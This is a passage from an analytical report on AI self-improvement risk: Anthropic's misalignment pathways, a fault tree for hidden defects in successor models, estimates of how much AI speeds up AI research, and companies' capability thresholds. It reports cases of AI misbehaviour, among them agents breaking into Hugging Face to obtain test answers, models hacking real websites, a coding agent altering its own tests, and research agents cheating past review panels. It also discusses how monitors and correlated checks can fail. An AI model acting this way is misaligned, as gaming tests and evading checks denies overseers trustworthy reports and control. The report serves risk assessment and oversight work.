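- causing harm elsewhere, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

The list breaks an abstract worry into specific pathways that Anthropic can investigate. For each one, Anthropic can ask whether a model is able to cause harm that way, whether it shows any inclination to do so, and whether existing safeguards would stop it.

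Mowshowitz objects that the pathways focus on intentional harm and leave out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing something else. February's threat model included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but he notes that the August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, and Mowshowitz argues that they also corrupted the training process without planning to. He credits the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the related point that a model that is careless when training another could produce a misaligned successor without being misaligned itself.

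Deliberate sabotage deserves special attention because a saboteur would try to hide, while a careless agent usually leaves traces. Monitoring that can catch sabotage should therefore often catch carelessness too, but only if someone looks at the traces. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review after OpenAI's incident. Carelessness should therefore be listed as a separate risk, with someone responsible for looking for it.

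### A fault tree for a hidden defect

Unlike a list of harms, a fault tree shows which failures have to happen together. Engineers put the unwanted event at the top and work downwards, asking at each level whether any one cause would be enough or whether several must coincide. Below is a small tree for the event "a company releases a successor with a hidden defect". P marks failures that the parent model could cause.

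- The company releases a successor with a hidden defect. *Both of these must happen:*
  - A defect enters the successor. *Any one of these is enough:*
    - The training data contain it (P).
    - A change to the training code introduces it (P).
    - The successor inherits a faulty skill or instruction (P).
    - A person sets the wrong objective.
  - Every check misses the defect. *All of these must happen:*
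    - The automatic tests pass it (P).
    - The AI reviewer approves it (P).
    - The human reviewer approves it after reading a summary by the parent model (P).

The risk of releasing a system with a hidden defect looks low if a defect has to get past three checks that fail independently. For example, if one successor system in ten has a defect and each check misses one defect in ten, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000.

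However, all three checks are marked P, so they may fail for the same reason. Suppose that 5% of defects fall into a blind spot of the parent model, and all three checks miss every one. The checks then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 of all defects, or about 5.1%. The chance of releasing a hidden defect rises about fiftyfold, to about one in 200, although each check still looks strong when tested separately.

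The tree also shows which improvements to the review are worth making. If the human reviewer becomes ten times as careful but still relies on the parent's summary, the overall risk falls by less than 2%. If the reviewer instead works from raw results and tests that the parent never touched, and therefore also catches nine in ten of the defects in the blind spot, the risk falls to about one in 1,700.

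These numbers are invented, and actual checks can be much weaker. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a coding agent's ordinary tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, while a specially designed set rejected 59.9%. They also report that extra AI judges add little when their errors are correlated, and that some cheating by research agents got past a separate panel with no members in common. So using a different model as the reviewer may not be enough to make a check independent.

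The letter P appears on both sides of the tree, so a single mistake by the parent can also affect both sides. A parent that misunderstands a permission rule may write code that breaks the rule and a test that accepts the code. The tests are then most likely to miss the very defects that the parent introduced. If the system can change its tests or approval rules, the assessor has to redraw the tree after each such change.

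### How to tell that the list is incomplete

A fault tree contains only failures that somebody thought of. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and argues that the risk outside its eight pathways is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument unsatisfying because it rests on Anthropic having tried hard to think of other pathways. Careful thought helps, but an assessor can also look for outside evidence that a list has gaps.

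A list of harm pathways may be incomplete if an event changes the overall risk rating without fitting any of them. Axios reported that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted Anthropic's higher risk rating in August, although the eight pathways do not directly cover cyberattacks. The company was right to react, and the change in rating also gave it a reason to add a pathway.

An assessor can make this check systematic by setting some incidents aside. Mowshowitz compares this to a held-out test set, the examples researchers keep out of a model's training so that they can test it fairly. If a developer prepared specifically for eight familiar threats, its answers on those eight are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Someone who did not write the list could collect recent incidents from several companies and try to match each to a chain. An incident that fits only when a definition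 is stretched suggests a gap in the list. Conitzer doubts that researchers clearly anticipated several of the safety failures of the past two years, so such a test would probably find gaps.

Disagreement among experts is another warning. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to agree on conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members' proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not send out probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so widely because the members were picturing fundamentally different outcomes. An assessor can ask several experts to list possible harms separately before they meet. If the lists barely overlap, each is probably incomplete.

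Testers should also search for harmful behaviour they have not specified in advance. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to alter its test software instead of bypassing a permission check. Repeating the permission test would never reveal this, but an open-ended search might. Monitors can help if they flag unexplained behaviour as well as behaviour that matches a known threat.

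Testers can use the results of such a search to estimate roughly how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures, a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If testers have found 40 failures and six causal chains have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will follow an unlisted chain is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate relies on the next failure coming from the same source as the first 40. In a self-improving system it will come from a later version, so the true figure may well be higher.

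## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

An assessor who worries that progress will outrun review needs to know how much AI is adding to the pace. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the pace of progress with AI to the pace without it. A company can measure how fast its models are improving, but it cannot observe how fast they would have improved over the same period without AI, so every estimate of the factor relies on indirect evidence.

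That evidence comes from different points in a sequence. Models become able to do research tasks, staff hand those tasks to them, research speeds up, and better models arrive sooner. A large gain at one point can lead to a smaller gain at the next. For example, an engineer who writes code eight times as fast still waits just as long for the chips to run an experiment.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

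A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can rerun it on a new model, which makes models easy to compare, but the tasks tend to be those that are easy to grade. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

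Each benchmark can also distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, so it becomes less useful as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero. Models that get nearly everything right are also hard to tell apart. The paper combines many benchmarks into a single statistical scale. If two models have taken the same easy test, and one of them has also taken a hard test with a third model, the scale can rank all three.

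METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement could have been anything from almost nothing to a factor of thirteen. The interval was this wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

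The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

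Even a reliable doubling time for AI time horizons is hard to interpret as evidence of acceleration, because one doubling can be much harder than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of models improving through the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to speed up even if their underlying ability grew at a constant pace.

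METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can most easily train models by trial and reward on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so models may score well on coding but have much weaker judgment about which research direction to choose.

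### Trials that take the AI away

A randomised trial comes closest to showing how long the same work would take without AI. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly selecting which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is a reason to distrust later self-reports.

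METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Better tools will make this problem worse. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first group refuses, the trial will measure a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It judged the data too unreliable to show the current effect.

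A successful trial would still measure only how quickly people finish particular tasks. It could not show whether those tasks were worth doing, or whether the company's research as a whole was moving faster.

### Asking the staff

A company can run a survey in an afternoon, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. The speed figure may be higher partly because AI also saves time on unimportant work. For example, it might build a researcher an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days.

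The value figures may be too high as well. METR examined seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

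METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls from October 2026, in which staff voted with emoji and said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also asked about speed, and such questions tend to produce higher estimates.

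METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people using the tools. It also hopes to survey the same workers again. They predicted a value gain of 2.5 times for March 2027, and comparing that forecast with their later answers would help show how seriously to take their estimates.

### What eight times more code implies

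Anthropic's count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what an eightfold rise in code per person would imply for a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to model output that needs more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

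Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher produces (ideas, experiments, writing), and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Suppose C rises eightfold while N stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old cancels N and leaves 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so the eightfold rise in code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.83.

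Code and other work may not combine in the way this estimate assumes, but Kwa tested a more general formula and found that it hardly matters. If more code is nearly useless without more ideas, researchers would have shifted their time away from coding. The eightfold rise in code output then implies an enormous speed-up per hour of coding, which frees time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would have shifted towards coding, so the speed-up per hour must be smaller. These two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code replaces other work.

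The share of time spent on coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, but is substantially uncertain about it. The same formula gives 8^0.3, or about 1.9, when β is 0.3, and 4.3 when β is 0.7.

The calculation's other weak point is that it counts each new line of code as equal to an old one, which is doubtful for several reasons.

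| Assumption | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| All code is alike, and half of working time went on coding | 2.83 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI code also needs 1.83 times as many lines | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial, where ten developers wrote longer code when they could use AI. It is very uncertain (the interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57), and Kwa calls it "sketchy". People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and they may spend longer coding because it has become more fun. One reader of Kwa's note objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI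 helps only with coding. If AI also raised other output by 30%, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa settles on about a 2.5-fold gain in one researcher's output, but a company's progress also depends on its computing power. Kwa converts the output gain into a research speed-up with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up in research equals the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55, with computing power held constant. A 2.83-fold output gain speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times, and a 2.5-fold gain by about 1.66 times. Doubling the pace of research would take about a 3.5-fold gain. This is why Anthropic could report in April that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of two, while its engineers were merging several times as much code as before.

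### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, instead measured how fast the company's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try out the models.

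Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after, and the later line was 1.9 times as steep. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is spread, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

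The figure also depends on which models METR counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 for Anthropic's public models alone and rose to 1.9 when recent internal ones were added. It fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up was not real.

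#### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, subjectively estimated at perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

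METR's figure of two compares the current rate of progress with the past rate, while an acceleration factor compares the current rate with what it would be without AI. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.2. The acceleration factor is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 if progress is at 1.3 times its old rate, and 2.1 if it is at 3 times. These figures rest on the assumption that AI's contribution adds to the others, and they leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

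The result of 1.7 is close to the one from merged code, which is mildly reassuring. But the code figures are from the spring and METR's are from the autumn, when Anthropic had stronger models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must by now be getting far more than 2.5 times as much done. Part of the progress in models comes from using more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra settles on around ten, and notes that this fits well with the staff's own estimate of 12. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the staff estimated speed and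 Cotra estimated useful work.

#### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR warned that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

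The redactions matter most for the 80% figure, because outsiders can plot the published AECI scores and argue about the slope but cannot see why METR credits most of it to AI. They also cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

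### Other explanations for the steeper trend

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and reward to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit from the same kind of training.

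This is a serious objection, and the public data cannot settle it. METR treated newer unreleased models as evidence that the change was lasting rather than a single jump, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change to a steeper line. Later data should help distinguish the two explanations, because the line should keep getting steeper as AI assistants improve if their help is the cause, but stay straight if the cause is a change in training method.

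Another possibility is that progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

The index may also make the acceleration look more general than it is. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. A fourth, which tested models without access to outside tools, showed no clear change, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

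### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its pace once without starting a runaway process. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's evidence is strong for the first stage but weaker for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

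Epidemiologists describe a loop like this with a reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above one and dies out if it is below one. In 2026 Burtsev proposed a "recursive reproduction number" for self-improvement. One simple way to calculate such a number is to divide the gain in ability from one round of improvement by the gain from the previous round, with computing power and human staff held constant.

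Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, the next three add 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, and the total gain never passes 50 (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If the ratio is 1.2, the next three add 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points, and the sixth round adds about 25. The first gain is the same in both cases, so measuring it gives little indication of whether later gains will shrink or grow.

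To use the reproduction number, an assessor needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, and Fithian's results show that hours of human work are not such a scale. The assessor also has to know how long a round takes, because a number slightly above one is far more urgent if rounds last a week than if they last a year. The hardest part is holding everything else constant. An assessor can do this for a small agent with a controlled comparison of the old and new improvement procedures, but a large company hires people and buys chips all year and cannot repeat the year without the new staff and chips. METR's factor of two therefore can't be used as a reproduction number, which might still be below one.

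### What companies should track

Each measure misses different things, so Chan and colleagues propose fourteen that companies and others can combine. Their recommendations for companies address three questions.

| What the company wants to know | Easier to track | Takes more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research? | Tests on AI research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
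| What is automation doing to oversight? | AI's use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents in which AI subverts controls; reviews of how well past oversight worked |
| How much of the research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers; division of computing power; share of research spending that goes on capital | Researchers' use of time |

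Any one of these measures could mislead. Spending could move from salaries to chips because AI is replacing researchers, or because chips have become more expensive. If researchers' records also show them spending less time on experiments and more on checking AI's work, automation becomes the more likely explanation.

The paper's most useful idea for a risk assessment is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster research produces more code and decisions to review, but AI can also help review them, so the gap could grow or shrink. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI's work. An acceleration factor of two is much less worrying if safety research and review have sped up equally. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided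 its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped show whether safety research was keeping pace, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Companies may not want to publish some of these figures. The paper suggests that governments confidentially collect the most sensitive ones, such as the division of computing power and incidents of subversion, and perhaps release industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

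### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the effect an assessor cares about, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Tests of research ability are leading indicators because a model must be able to do a task before staff can delegate it. Additions to the list of what AI is permitted to do can also be early signs. Merged code and staff time show automation that is already happening. The trend in overall capability lags behind all of these because it becomes visible only after several generations of models have been developed more quickly.

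An acceleration in the AECI can take weeks to detect. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration adds a little over one point a month. Two of the internal models each scored 1.6 to 1.7 points away from a public model of the same date, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. An assessor would therefore have to wait about six weeks for the acceleration to exceed the difference between two such versions, and longer to be confident that the trend had accelerated.

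Leading indicators give more warning but also more false alarms, because a model can pass a test of research skill without making anyone's research faster. They suit decisions that are easy to reverse, such as holding a longer review or running a limited trial before wide internal use. The company can later check the leading indicators against the lagging figures and drop any that were wrong.

In its review of the February risk report, METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators. Anthropic had one by August. Its public report then put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they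 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. At one new model every month or two, Anthropic could have produced two to four more by then.

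## Company thresholds that call for stronger safeguards

Measuring acceleration improves safety only if someone acts on the result. Developers set capability thresholds to try to decide in advance when they will act. Each threshold has a trigger, a way to tell whether models have reached it, and a response that the company has promised or at least planned.

A company that needs six months to build stronger security needs a trigger that its models reach at least six months before the security becomes necessary. The faster the models improve, the further the trigger must be set below the capability level that requires that security. Self-improvement makes this margin hard to set because progress may accelerate. If the pace doubles, models gain as much in six months as they used to gain in a year.

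### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The fourth concerns automated research in any field where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this fourth threshold only in AI research, because models are strongest there, progress is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

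Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as up to five times the cost of the staff.

The other route is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate. It makes this comparison both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
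- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

#### What doubled progress means

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples its training compute in a year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together increase "effective" scale ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, the developer would make two years of this progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

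If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers would have to become to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that this would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed, which the post takes to mean about 40-fold. Redwood's own guess is that speeding up the staff's labour about fivefold would be enough, and by its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around eightfold. In October Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster.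 That is far more than enough to double progress by Redwood's guess, but less than a third of what Anthropic's estimate requires. Until it is clear how staff speedups convert into progress, a staff survey can't show whether the company has crossed its threshold.

#### "Observe or expect"

Because the condition uses the word "expect," Anthropic can act on a forecast before faster progress shows up in finished models. But the policy doesn't specify how confident the forecast must be or how far ahead it may extend. Someone could claim the condition is met whether they expect the doubling next month or in three years.

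Anthropic's July revision also clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose the easy ideas have run out, so that progress without AI would be half as fast as before, and AI restores the old pace. The acceleration factor is 2, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel the speed-up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

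#### What Anthropic plans to do

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, and examine Claude's alignment systematically. It also plans to try to outperform its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its own safeguards, and to publish risk reports on the results, with outside review.

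The industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models won't lead to catastrophe. The argument has to address threats from attackers backed by the most capable states, from malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, and from the models themselves. It also has to allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence. A company could finish every project in Anthropic's own plan and still be unable to make this argument.

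### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if the model were a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it produced a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company sustained that pace for several months.

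The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The framework recommends a degree of security for each level, using a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks defences by the strength of the attackers they can withstand.

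OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed their wording since 2025.

| Trigger | Measure | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution (July 2026) | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | The company's plan of security research, logging, alignment assessment and reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic, acceleration (July 2026) | Observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | The same plan |
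| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help equal to a strong research engineer for every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
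| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security at about RAND level 3, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Full automation of any team working on AI, at comparable cost | Security at about RAND level 4, and a safety case as above |

OpenAI's High level concerns the help each researcher gets, so a company could reach it while its overall progress was still well short of double. Its Critical level requires much faster progress than Anthropic's threshold does. If ordinary progress is ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times the pace would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. OpenAI's response at the Critical level is a halt, the strongest in the table, while Anthropic's own plan doesn't require it to stop anything at its lower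 threshold.

Google DeepMind does not define "substantially" with a number. This avoids disputes over results close to a threshold, such as whether 1.97 counts as 2, but it leaves outsiders with no figure to check.

Some large developers have had no threshold for automated AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Amazon's 2025 framework did include a threshold for automated AI research.

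### How Anthropic's threshold worked in practice

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of two, but it was less sure in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

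METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2 and no method of estimating acceleration is nearly that precise. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the report's coverage date. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The two organisations agreed more about the facts than about how to describe them.

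The estimated speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that it was at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. It was about 1.7 in a later system card and 1.9 in METR's November estimate. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding internal models to the data, so these estimates don't show that the pace itself rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

#### The determination of 10 November

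Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. A prospectus is the document in which a company planning to sell shares to the public tells investors about its risks. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined that the threshold had been met.

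Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This explains the apparent contradiction with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. There, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. Anthropic was therefore relying on the acceleration route and on the word "expect".

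Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted report, had argued four days earlier that the company had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is natural if the comparison is with past progress, as in METR's estimate of a doubling. But METR's estimates imply a factor of only about 1.7 compared with progress without AI. Read strictly, Anthropic's policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, so METR's central figures don't quite establish that the threshold had been crossed by October. A determination based on expectation doesn't have to settle whether it already had been.

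As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR likewise found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Readers cannot check the November forecast because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The material it redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts of how future models would score. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the news.

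### Do the triggers fire too late?

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Models produced by faster research may therefore be working on their successors before the company acts. A threshold based on automation can be reached even later, because research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument in its February risk report missed this possibility.

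OpenAI's Critical level has the same weakness. Its lagging sign is sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace, or about four weeks per model generation. Three months at that pace would produce three new generations before the sign confirmed the level. The other sign, a superhuman research scientist, could confirm it sooner if OpenAI had a test that could identify one. But Anthropic has found that its most concrete tests of research ability no longer detect gains between its strongest models.

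The best reply to this criticism is that Anthropic's threshold requires only that the company "expect" the doubling, and Anthropic acted on that expectation before a finished model had proved it. This reply would be stronger if the policy specified what kind of forecast is enough. Without that, a cautious company could act a year ahead, while a reluctant one could wait until the doubling was obvious.

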